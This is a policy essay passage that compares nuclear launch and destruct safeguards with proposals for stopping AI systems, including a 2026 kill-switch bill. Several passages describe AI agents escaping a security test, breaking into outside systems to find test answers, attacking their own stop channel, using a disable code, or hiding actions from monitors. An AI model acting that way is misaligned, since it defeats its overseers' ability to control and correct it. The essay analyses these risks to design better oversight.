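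A veto also requires a working connection, since a launch centre that has dropped off the network presumably can't veto anything until it reconnects. In 2010 a fault at F. E. Warren Air Force Base affected 50 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate it, and switched control of all 50 to a single launch centre, which normally controls ten. The Air Force found no evidence of tampering and said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch.

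Silence affects a Minuteman missile differently from how it affected a bomber. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* reports that crews have to send their missiles what amounts to a stand-down order every six hours. If neither the crew nor any other launch centre responds to the prompt for this order within ten minutes, the missiles start listening for a launch command from an aircraft. They still need a valid order to launch, so a crew's death neither fires nor disables them.

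An AI system could use the same idea for stop orders. If it lost contact with its main controller, it would begin to accept stop orders from a backup holder, who could not stop it at any other time. The backup would need equally strong protection, because otherwise an attacker could cut off the main controller to use the weaker backup.

Crews have also had to deal with missiles that seemed about to launch without an order. Blair cites a 1962 Minuteman manual that describes an alarm that meant a missile had met about half the conditions for launch. One more error or malfunction could start the countdown. Crews could make the missile calibrate itself, which would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, Strategic Air Command's only remaining option was to park a truck in neutral on the silo lid. If the lid blew sideways, the truck might fall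 in and crush the missile. Security teams parked trucks on lids several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of false signs that a launch was in progress.

The calibration step is worth copying because it took effect quickly, did no damage and gave people time to prepare something more drastic. An AI operator could similarly cut an agent's outside connections for two hours while engineers decided whether to shut down the whole service. People resort to something like the truck when nobody has designed the next step, and staff at an unprepared data centre might have to pull out cables.

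### Disabling a weapon before captors can use it

Guards who are about to lose a nuclear weapon to attackers need a way to make it useless. Some American weapons have a command that wrecks essential components without causing a nuclear explosion. Elliott lists the B83 bomb as one whose permissive action link (PAL) can destroy vital parts. Shooting the bomb and not the pilot, as Harold Agnew advised the young sentry in Germany, would have been a cruder way to disable the weapon.

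A person decides when to use command disablement, whereas the PAL's lockout waits for a thief to enter wrong codes. An owner who disables a weapon by mistake loses unusually little, because the weapon was about to be lost anyway and only one bomb is wasted. Hesitating could put a working bomb in hostile hands. But the guards have to act while they can still reach the weapon or send it a signal.

A company could do something similar if thieves got into the computers that held its model weights. If it stored the weights only in encrypted form, it could erase the 256-bit key and make hundreds of gigabytes unreadable. It would also have to switch off any machines already running the model. Unlike the bomb's owner, the company could recover the model afterwards if it kept a spare key somewhere else, but it would have to guard the spare too. Erasing the key would achieve nothing if the thieves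 had already copied the decrypted weights.

### Destroying a missile after launch

Test missiles carry explosives so that a safety officer on the ground can destroy one that flies off course, but operational US nuclear missiles don't. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argues that they should, and that the destruct codes could be kept safe from an enemy. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, make a similar case and confirm that the United States still can't recall or deactivate a nuclear missile after launch.

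Part of the argument rests on a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It requires a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch to immediately make every effort to destroy it or render it harmless. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the United States had built nothing that could do this to a missile in flight. But a promise to make every effort in an emergency isn't clearly a promise to build the equipment beforehand, which weakens the treaty argument. It is more troubling that Frankel found no official study of destroying missiles in flight, though he searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former senior officials.

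A system for destroying missiles in flight would have about half an hour to work. Allen and Levin divide the flight of a land-based missile into about five minutes of powered ascent, 20 to 25 minutes of coasting through space, and roughly a minute of re-entry, when hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals. The satellites that watch for foreign launches could also detect American ones. Frankel expected the decision to destroy a missile to take longer than the ascent, so he favoured using a coded signal, relayed by satellite, to destroy the warhead in space. He calculated that this would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts. The main costs would be the satellites and the changes to the warheads' outer shells.

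The people who may order a launch would also decide whether to destroy a missile, since only they can say whether the launch was authorised. Frankel added two rules for lower levels. Where commanders can't decide on a launch themselves, different people should operate the launch and destruct controls. And if a lower level receives the power to launch, it must also receive the power to destroy. Both rules would suit an AI company. An engineer who starts a risky test shouldn't be the only one able to end it, and a regional office that can start tests without asking headquarters should also be able to stop them without asking.

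A radio signal that disarmed the warhead would be the cheapest method, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might fire back. The destruction therefore has to be visible. The launching country could fake a conventional explosion while the warhead stayed intact and on course. Frankel considered a very small nuclear explosion high in space, which other countries could confirm from its X-rays. A cruise missile could turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where radar could see it, and broadcast its change of course.

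#### The stolen code

The military objected that a destruct system would give the enemy a way to disarm the United States. Allen and Levin take their account of this objection from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, said that enemy agents could use any recall or self-destruct mechanism to "dud" the weapons. His command refused to fit one to operational missiles for fear that the Soviets would find a way to blow them all up in flight. Such an attack would violate the requirement that weapons always work when ordered, and would do so for the whole force at once, whereas an accidental launch might involve a single missile.

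An enemy could try to guess the code. Frankel proposed a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. If the missile accepted only 100 tries during its flight, the chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 43 million.

An enemy might instead intercept a new code as the missile and the control centre exchanged it. To protect the code, both would hold a copy of a second random string, the key. The sender compares the code with the key, digit by digit, and sends a 1 where they match and a 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the message is 010011. The control centre compares the message with its key in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the code, because every possible code would fit the message with some key. This works only if nobody uses a key twice and the key reaches both ends without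 a spy seeing it.

Protecting the codes from spies is the hardest part. Frankel would store the codes in separate groups, so that a spy at one missile field could betray only the codes for the missiles there, and would split some codes between sites. He admitted that no principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

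He proposed a second code to disable the destruct system. The missiles would obey a destruct order in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided to attack, the command centre could send the disable code, and the missiles would ignore every destruct order, including a stolen one. Nobody could turn the system back on by radio.

This is a good but incomplete reply to the fear of stolen codes. The disable code would have to reach the missiles during a nuclear war, when communications might be failing. Until it did, a stolen destruct code would still work. A rogue commander with the disable code could also make an unauthorised launch impossible to stop, so Frankel suggested keeping that code at a high level of command even when launch authority had passed further down.

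#### More time to decide, or more reason to launch

A destruct system would also affect launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before the enemy's weapons land. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the Army officer William Odom advised dropping this option from the US war plan, and that George W. Bush, as a presidential candidate, warned that high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch. With a destruct system, leaders who fired on a warning would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether it was real. Frankel thought this would make the threat to launch on warning more believable, and so a better deterrent.

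Being able to destroy missiles in flight could also make leaders too willing to launch them. Frankel considered whether a president might "play chicken" with missiles he could still destroy, and thought it unlikely. A more serious problem is that the other country would see the missiles approaching and have to choose its response before learning whether they would be destroyed. The destruct system would also have to stay on throughout those 20 minutes, so anyone with a stolen code could destroy the missiles.

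AI companies face the same temptation. A developer that trusts its off switch may release a system it would otherwise have tested for longer, and being able to stop the system later does not help the people it harms before then.

Retired submarine commanders, by contrast, firmly opposed PALs on their missiles and were very uncomfortable with the destruct system because it added complexity and might fail. When pressed, though, some preferred it to a PAL. Frankel explained that preventing a commander from firing is not the same as reversing the shot afterwards. AI operators may likewise accept an outside power to stop a running system more easily than a rule requiring permission to start it.

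#### Where the matter stands

The dispute depends largely on how likely each kind of launch is. Frankel believed that during the Cold War an unauthorised launch may have been about as likely as an authorised one. If that is right, and if a destruct system would work nine times in ten and an enemy would have a 1% chance of holding the codes, the system would stop 90 of every 100 unauthorised launches and expose one of every 100 authorised launches to destruction by the enemy. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the difference in scale between losing one missile and losing most of the force. They also ignore deterrence, since an enemy that wrongly believed it held the codes might attack because of that belief.

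Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, think officials have underestimated modern security. They propose a one-way radio link, with codes the military would set just before launch, so that an enemy who had studied the design still wouldn't know the key. They want it in Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman. Better encryption makes it harder to forge a destruct order, but it doesn't help against an insider who hands over a genuine key.

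Congress required, and President Biden ordered, an independent "fail-safe" review of US nuclear systems, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats. The review was about the wider problem of preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Other nuclear states would have reason to welcome an American destruct system because they would be the targets of a mistaken launch. Frankel suggested that the two superpowers launch the relay satellites together.

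### How an AI service differs from a missile in flight

A missile has to accept destruct orders for half an hour, while an AI service may need to accept stop orders for years. Frankel's short code would not stay secure that long, because an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second could try all 4.3 billion combinations in about 50 days. If stop orders used digital signatures instead, the main danger would be theft of the signing key.

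The long life of an AI service also lets its operator test the stop every month on a few machines and restart them a minute later. Testing a destruct system on an armed missile would destroy the missile.

The fear that an enemy could steal the codes kept destruct systems off missiles. That fear is much weaker for most AI, because a stolen stop code would normally cause an outage, not a military defeat. It becomes serious when a country relies on AI to run its power grid or air defences. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes the nuclear version, in which one state hacks another's command system, makes its weapons unusable and uses the temporary advantage to coerce it. An enemy could use a national AI stop channel in the same way, when the country most needed its systems.

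Frankel's remedy of separate codes for separate missile fields applies directly to AI systems. If each company and each data centre had its own stop key, a thief with one key could cause only a local outage. A government could still order a general shutdown by using many keys, though this would be slower than using a single key.

His disable code is a poor model for AI systems. Military commanders may want a similar way to prevent anyone from stopping an AI system during a battle. The code removes a missile's safeguard for half an hour at most, but it could remove an AI system's for months, and the system might find the code and use it to disable its own safeguard. Any such exemption should expire within hours and leave the operator's switch working.

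A missile also can't attack the satellite that relays its destruct signal, whereas an AI agent with network access might attack its own stop channel. That channel therefore has to run on equipment the agent can't reach, and the operator should assume the agent knows the channel exists.

Others may also need evidence that the stop has worked, just as the target of a mistaken launch would need to see the missile destroyed. Frankel wanted the launching country to send the exact time, position and trajectory of the missile over a hotline so that the other side could check. A company attacked by an escaped AI agent couldn't tell from the end of the attack alone whether the agent had stopped or was hiding. The agent's developer could send the company the accounts and network addresses the agent had used, and the time it was shut off, to compare with the company's own logs.

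## Sole authority over launch: what the system checks and what it does not

Locks, paired officers and recall signals all depend on people being able to tell a valid order from an invalid one. In the United States, only the president can validly order the use of any of the nearly 4,000 weapons in the nuclear stockpile. Under this arrangement, called sole authority, the president doesn't have to consult anyone or get anyone's agreement first. Nearly all of the many checks in the launch procedure that Knight-Boyle describes establish whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise.

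### From warning to launch

Peter Feaver distinguished two situations at a November 2017 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). The military may wake the president because missiles seem to be on their way, or the president may wake the military. The launch procedure was built for an incoming attack, when time is short.

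The process begins when satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, almost at once after launch, and send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Ground radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers compare the two sources because they rely on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to mislead both. This checks the facts, but it can't be conclusive. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that officers can be very confident in a warning but almost never certain. The president may also have to decide before the radar data arrive.

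Officers then bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and finally the president. If the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the officer in charge at the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference, where an adviser can say that a strike would be a mistake. But advisers may be unreachable, and the president is free to ignore them or not to consult them. In an attack, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

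The president's options are in the "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase that is always nearby. Jimmy Carter complained that an early version was too dense, so planners cut it down to a version that a later aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. Lawyers have already checked each option against the law of armed conflict, which requires a strike to be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and keep civilian harm proportionate to the military aim. The president can also ask for a new option, which lawyers review more quickly.

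This legal review is the closest the procedure comes to examining the substance of an order, but most of it takes place before anyone knows the circumstances. The Defense Department is also adding to the president's menu of nuclear options, according to testimony by the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby quoted in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). More options may let a president choose a smaller strike, but they don't help with deciding whether to strike at all.

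To order a launch, the president reads a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates the code daily. If the code matches, staff at the command centre know they are dealing with the president, but they can't tell from it whether the president is sober, well informed or calm.

The command centre turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message and can send it within a minute. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their safe. A match proves that the message is genuine, but the crews can't tell from it why the president wants the strike or whether the United States is under attack. The two-person rule guards against a crew member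 acting alone. Land-based missiles could leave within two minutes of the crews receiving the order, and submarine missiles in about 15 minutes.

If the president wakes the military, the steps are much the same but there is no deadline. General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He said an officer who saw no reason for the call should ask for more information and not simply refuse. Feaver similarly told the senators that the president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process. Those questions are probably the best protection against a sudden, irrational order, but people have to choose to ask them.

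### Lost identity codes

Knight-Boyle mentions three presidents who were separated from their identity codes. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket. Ronald Reagan's case is better established. After a gunman shot him in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card inside, and the FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin. Reagan had also been separated from the aide with the briefcase.

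A lost card might help an impostor, but the impostor would still have to reach the command centre and sound like the president. The greater danger is probably that the real president can't prove who he is without it. If the president is attacked, the country might also urgently need a valid order.

If the Clinton story is true, nobody made sure for months that the president still had his card. An official with the authority to stop an AI system could lose a security key just as easily. Asking each holder to sign a harmless test message every week would reveal a missing key within a week.

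### How one person came to decide

Sole authority began in August 1945, when President Truman ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. A 1946 law moved the weapons from the army to a civilian commission. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, defense officials asked for them back. The bombs had no locks yet, so anyone who held one could use it. Truman refused, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

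That year the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for a high-level decision on whether the United States intended to use atomic weapons in a war, according to a book extract published by CrimeReads. The National Security Council responded with *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30, and adopted its conclusions in September 1948. NSC-30 leaves the decision to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required", and advises against deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances to use the bomb. The drafters thought nobody could predict the next war well enough, and feared that any sign of hesitation might encourage a Soviet attack. NSC-30 therefore deliberately set no test for the president's decision, and the launch procedure still has no such test.

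The justification for sole authority later reversed. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina argue that presidential control was originally meant to prevent the bomb from ever being used again and had nothing to do with speed. But during the Korean War, Truman was already defending it as his freedom to act, and he refused to give the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, a written promise to consult him. A 1958 agreement with Britain and 1962 NATO guidelines promised consultation only if circumstances or time allowed. As the Soviet threat grew, the main argument for sole authority became that only one person could answer a surprise attack within minutes.

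The same rule has served first the never requirement and then the always requirement, but it is not a perfect fit for either. President Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that he had it for historical reasons.

### What officers can do about an illegal order

American military law requires service members to obey legal orders and refuse illegal ones. Kehler told the senators that this applied to nuclear orders too. He said that if such an order had reached him without proper review, he would have replied that he had a question and wasn't ready to proceed. When asked what would happen then, he said he didn't know exactly.

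Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, said that if a commander refused a launch order, the president could have the defense secretary order the commander to comply. If the commander still refused, the president could replace the secretary or the commander, though McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis. A refusal may therefore only delay a determined president.

Few people are in a position to refuse a launch order. Officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command can see the warning data and question the president. Launch crews can do neither, and they presume that an order from above is legal. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior commanders' role is to advise the president, then transmit and carry out the president's decision. An officer who disobeys a legal order can face five years' confinement in peacetime and death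 in wartime. McKeon knew of no precise legal test for proportionality that such an officer could apply.

An order can also be legal but unwise. Weaver gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considered it proportionate if the president could show that it would have that effect. He worried more about a president who became erratic during a war, when a strike is easier to justify, than about one who suddenly went mad on an ordinary day.

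Senior officials have sometimes tried to add an unofficial check. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to consult him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before carrying out a nuclear order from President Nixon. Knight-Boyle treats this as established, but the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith notes in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* that historians dispute it. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if a nuclear order came. The chairman isn't in the chain of command, so they had no duty to wait for his view. Such checks might prevent a disaster, but they also give a veto to someone who was neither elected nor given that power by law.

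Goldsmith, writing during the 2026 war with Iran, seriously doubts that officers would refuse an illegal order now. He notes that government lawyers approved strikes on boats after accepting, without question, the president's claim that the country was at war with drug cartels. Nobody has tested whether the same would happen with a nuclear order, but the episode is a reason not to rely on legal review when the president can choose the reviewers.

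### Proposals for reform

Past reforms mainly tried to prevent launches that the president hadn't ordered. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, explains that reformers now focus on unwise first strikes that a president has ordered. The Iran war made this concern more urgent. In April, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called on Congress to intervene after Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump's psychological characteristics increased the risk of unwise nuclear use.

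#### A second official's consent

At the 2017 hearing, Senator Tom Udall asked whether someone such as the vice president should also have to approve a first strike. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in 2025 would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Two security scholars, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, would have the defense secretary certify that the order was valid and the attorney general certify that it was legal, unless the country was under attack.

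Knight-Boyle objects that this would in effect give unelected officials a veto over the commander in chief, which may be unconstitutional. The president also appoints these officials, so they may not be much of a check. If the second official were dead or unreachable, or disagreed, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. Betts and Waxman's exception largely answers this last point, but creates a new argument over what counts as an attack. The vice president would be a stronger choice in one respect, because he or she is elected and can't be dismissed by the president. McKeon was still unconvinced that diluting the president's authority was wise.

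#### A vote of Congress

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a bill to require Congress's approval for a nuclear first strike, arguing that such a strike is obviously an act of war. McKeon's testimony partly supports them, since he thought that starting a war with a nuclear-armed state would already need Congress's approval, whatever weapons the United States used. Knight-Boyle replies that presidents often use force without approval, that the limits of their war powers are unclear, and that the bill doesn't properly deal with wars already under way. Dumbacher adds that few members of Congress have backed bills of this kind.

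Curlee (2026) reports in *Hold Fast* that both houses of Congress voted in June 2026 to withdraw American troops from the war with Iran, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. The war went on because the resolution didn't have the force of law. A statute requiring approval before a first strike would be stronger. It would give officers a clear legal reason to refuse an unapproved strike, so they wouldn't have to rely on their own view of proportionality.

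#### Less pressure to launch on warning

Perry and Collina propose taking land-based missiles off high alert and ending the option to launch them before an attack lands. Their silos are in known places, so a president who trusts a warning has to fire the missiles quickly or risk losing them. If the missiles couldn't be launched within minutes, a false alarm would be less likely to start a war.

Weaver has two objections to taking missiles off alert. The Minuteman guidance system was built to stay on, and often fails to restart after maintenance. And if both the United States and Russia took missiles off alert, they might race to restore them in a crisis, and whoever finished first would have a reason to strike. He would instead send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert during a crisis, so that losing the land-based missiles mattered less, but an enemy could see that as preparation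 for an attack.

Dumbacher notes that the president can already wait out an attack, because enough American weapons would survive to strike back. Under another proposal, "decide under attack", the president would choose to retaliate but schedule the launch for later. She expects the military to resist because of the effect on deterrence and on allies' confidence. Feaver suggests that better missile defences could also buy time. Knight-Boyle answers that Russia and China could build more missiles to overwhelm them.

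After reviewing these proposals, Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that the only real solution is to eliminate them. This seems too pessimistic about first strikes. The most serious practical objection to requiring a second signature is that it could prevent a reply to an attack, and that objection doesn't apply if nobody is attacking. The constitutional objection remains, but it concerns what American law permits, not whether two people would decide better than one.

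### One holder or several for an AI stop

Authentication blocks orders from impostors, but it would not have stopped the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which was genuine. An AI stop order can be much longer than 150 characters, so it could state the evidence, the systems it covers and when it expires. The company and a court could then judge whether it was justified.

The need for speed is a reason not to require several people to agree, but several people could still each have the authority to act alone. If five officials could each stop an AI system, one of them could do it as quickly as a sole holder, and probably sooner, since at least one is more likely to be awake. The risk of abuse favors requiring agreement. Whether that is worth the delay depends partly on whether stopping something really is safer than starting it.

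#### The case that stopping is different

Any check on a launch has to come first, but most stops can be undone, so a stop can take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. Suppose a review takes six hours and there is a 5% chance that the AI system is dangerous. Leaving a dangerous system running does $100 million of harm an hour, and stopping a safe one costs $1 million an hour. Leaving the system on during the review then has an expected cost of $30 million (5% of $600 million), while switching it off has an expected cost of $5.7 million (95% of $6 million). Switching it off first is much cheaper, and the reviewers can still take the same time and care.

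The president also has the authority to stop nuclear operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the communications system is meant to ensure the authorised "employment and/or termination" of those operations. Requiring a second signature on Truman's August 1945 order to halt atomic bombing could only have made another bombing more likely.

The duty of the person who receives the order may change too. An officer who doubts that a launch is legal should hold back, because a launch can't be undone, but an engineer who doubts that a brief AI stop is legal should usually obey and let the company challenge it within hours. If every engineer could demand to be convinced first, a company could delay any stop it disliked.

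#### The case that it is not

An official could abuse the authority to stop AI systems. They could shut down a political opponent's AI tools in the week before an election, and restoring the service later wouldn't undo any effect on the result. They could also stop every system except those of a favoured company, which would gain customers and power while its rivals were offline. Because stopping seems cautious, people may scrutinise such an order less than they should.

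A sole holder can also abuse the power by refusing to use it. A president who won't launch may weaken deterrence, but no bomb goes off. If the only official who can stop an AI system is a friend of the company's owner, that official may let a dangerous system keep running. This is a strong objection to sole authority over AI stops, even for people who think stopping is nearly always safe.

#### Where the balance lies

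The risk that a holder refuses to act is another reason to let any one of several officials briefly stop a system that few people urgently need. The danger of abuse matters more when a stop lasts longer or affects more people. A national shutdown lasting weeks should require agreement from others, and so should even a brief stop of software that runs a power grid, unless the danger is immediate.

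The people who have to agree must also be independent of one another. The president can dismiss the defense secretary, which makes the secretary a weak check on a launch. An official whom the first holder can dismiss would be just as weak a check on a long AI shutdown.

The black book is also worth copying. Lawyers and engineers could prepare a short list of AI stops in advance, from suspending one agent to closing a data centre, and work out the legal basis and likely damage of each. An official in a hurry could then choose a stop that others had already examined. The official could still misjudge whether a stop was needed, so it should be reviewed after it takes effect.

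## Who could order an AI system stopped under the proposals of 2026

No American law yet names an official who may order a dangerous AI system shut down. Lawmakers and state officials proposed several such powers between July and November 2026, but none was in force by early December. But the federal government had already used an export law to stop two AI models.

### A stop by export licence

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 was a one-page letter from the commerce secretary to Anthropic's chief executive. According to *The Captured Exception*, a newsletter essay from Harmonious Discourse, the letter required Anthropic to get an individually validated export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, released three days earlier. The restriction covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own engineers in California, and both models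 were off worldwide by midnight.

The procedure was very effective at avoiding a missed stop, since one official signed a letter and the company complied the same day. But it offered almost no protection against a wrongful stop, because there was no hearing and no published rule for Anthropic to read beforehand. Alan Rozenshtein criticised this lack of a legal standard.

The order was also a legal version of a lock on running. The department made foreigners' access to the models depend on a licence, so it didn't have to tell Anthropic to switch anything off, and the models would stay unavailable to foreigners for as long as officials did nothing. The block turned out to be temporary. Still, a licence requirement means the company has to persuade the government to end the stop, whereas the government has to act to prolong a stop if the order expires.

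Another dispute shows why a company might doubt the government's motives. The Defense Department tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. Unlike a stop order, a blacklist prevents purchases but leaves the models running. But officials who would use a blacklist to punish a company for its speech might also use a stop order, which would hurt the company far more. The ruling suggests that courts can restrain such abuse, but a stop order would take effect before a judge had time to rule.

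### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the main proposal in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order the companies to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026.

The companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down completely. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are close to the prepared list of stops modeled on the president's black book. Moving operations to a backup or an earlier version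 would also reduce the harm of a wrongful stop.

The duty applies to companies that offer a covered technology to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also qualify. This matters for agents, because the harness and the model may belong to different firms.

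Both thresholds could leave the secretary unable to stop a dangerous model. A start-up that released its first powerful model in January would have had no revenue from it the year before, so the secretary couldn't order the company to do anything. The bill also uses current prices, so a model can fall below the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved, a training run that costs $150 million today would cost $75 million, and the law would no longer apply to the model, even though it would be just as dangerous. The secretary could fix both gaps, since the bill requires new definitions within 90 days and an update every year.

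#### The decision to order a stop

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber defence arm. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. This is slightly stricter than the rule for a nuclear launch, which the president alone can order. But the president can dismiss both secretaries and the director of national intelligence, so they are poor checks on one another if the White House is pressing for a wrongful stop or against a necessary one.

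Before giving an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. One kind is a disaster, in which a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. An incident also occurs if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. These count even if they cause no harm, so the secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster.

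The requirement is much stricter for a dangerous system that behaves as designed. Suppose a model reliably helps anyone who asks for help breaking into computer networks. Because it hasn't hidden anything or resisted anyone, the secretary might have to wait until someone used it to do serious damage. The Commerce Department's order in June concerned models of roughly this kind. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that Anthropic's models had such advanced hacking abilities that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The office presents the bill as the remedy, but the new power wouldn't have applied, because an ability to hack isn't a covered incident.

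Brad Carson, a supporter of the bill and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, seems to have made the same mistake. He praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. But the emergency power requires an incident. The words "credible risk" appear only among the matters the secretary should consider when writing rules about what companies must be able to do.

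At the other extreme, the test of an unintended goal could cover trivial cases. A shopping agent that buys an unwanted item to earn a discount is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that any action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

That wording leaves out the harm a wrongful stop would do. The nature and immediacy of an incident affect the probability of danger and the harm from a missed stop, but the harm from a wrongful stop depends on other facts, such as how many hospitals use the system. The bill requires the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders. A court might read it into the word "proportionate", though it would be safer to add it to the bill.

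An emergency order could also target individual users. It may include any of the actions a company must be able to take, including suspending an account that the secretary has identified as posing a risk of breaking the service's terms. After a real incident, an official could therefore try to use the order to cut off particular people who had little to do with the incident. The proportionality rule should prevent this, but the suspended users couldn't invoke it through the bill's appeal process, which is open only to the company.

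### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible because testers often test whether a model will deceive its monitors or resist being switched off. If a company had to report every such result to the government as an incident, it might run fewer tests.

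But the escape of OpenAI's agents in July began during a security test. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems the incident caused. The published draft is stamped July 13, eight days before the disclosure, so its drafters can hardly have had this case in mind when they wrote the exclusion.

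The government could reasonably have argued that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production systems were not one. OpenAI could have replied that "other structured testing" has no such definition, and that the agents were still working on the test when they broke in, since they were looking for its answers. A court might well have sided with the government, but the secretary would have had to decide whether to issue the order while the agents were active, with a real chance that it was unlawful.

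A narrower exclusion would avoid the problem. It could cover only conduct inside the test environment, and lapse as soon as a system reaches a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. Companies could still provoke their models freely in tests, and would lose the protection only if a test failed to contain the system.

The bill is also slightly unclear about whether it covers a model that has never been released. The July agents ran partly on a research prototype, which had no customers. The bill covers companies based on their revenue, but its definition of a covered technology depends on development cost. The more natural reading is that once a company qualifies through its commercial products, the secretary can also order it to stop an expensive prototype. Congress should make this power explicit, since dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in prototypes.

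### After the order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system had done, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. The department would then verify the stop through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Preserving the weights would keep the stop reversible, and the records might show investigators what went wrong.

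#### Appeals

The company would have 48 hours from the order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force during the review, which suits a stop that can take effect before it is reviewed. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait seven days and receive no reasons. If a mistaken stop costs $1 million an hour, seven days would cost $168 million, compared with $6 million for a six-hour review.

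The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require it to wait for the secretary's answer, and the court could probably suspend the order while it considered the case. This is a safeguard against abuse that has no equivalent for a nuclear launch, but it works only if the company is willing to petition. A hospital that had lost its scheduling software could not file the petition itself, and a company that depended on government contracts might choose not to.

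The secretary would have to report each order and the determination behind it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit. This exemption would protect trade secrets but could make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a stop was justified.

#### Restart

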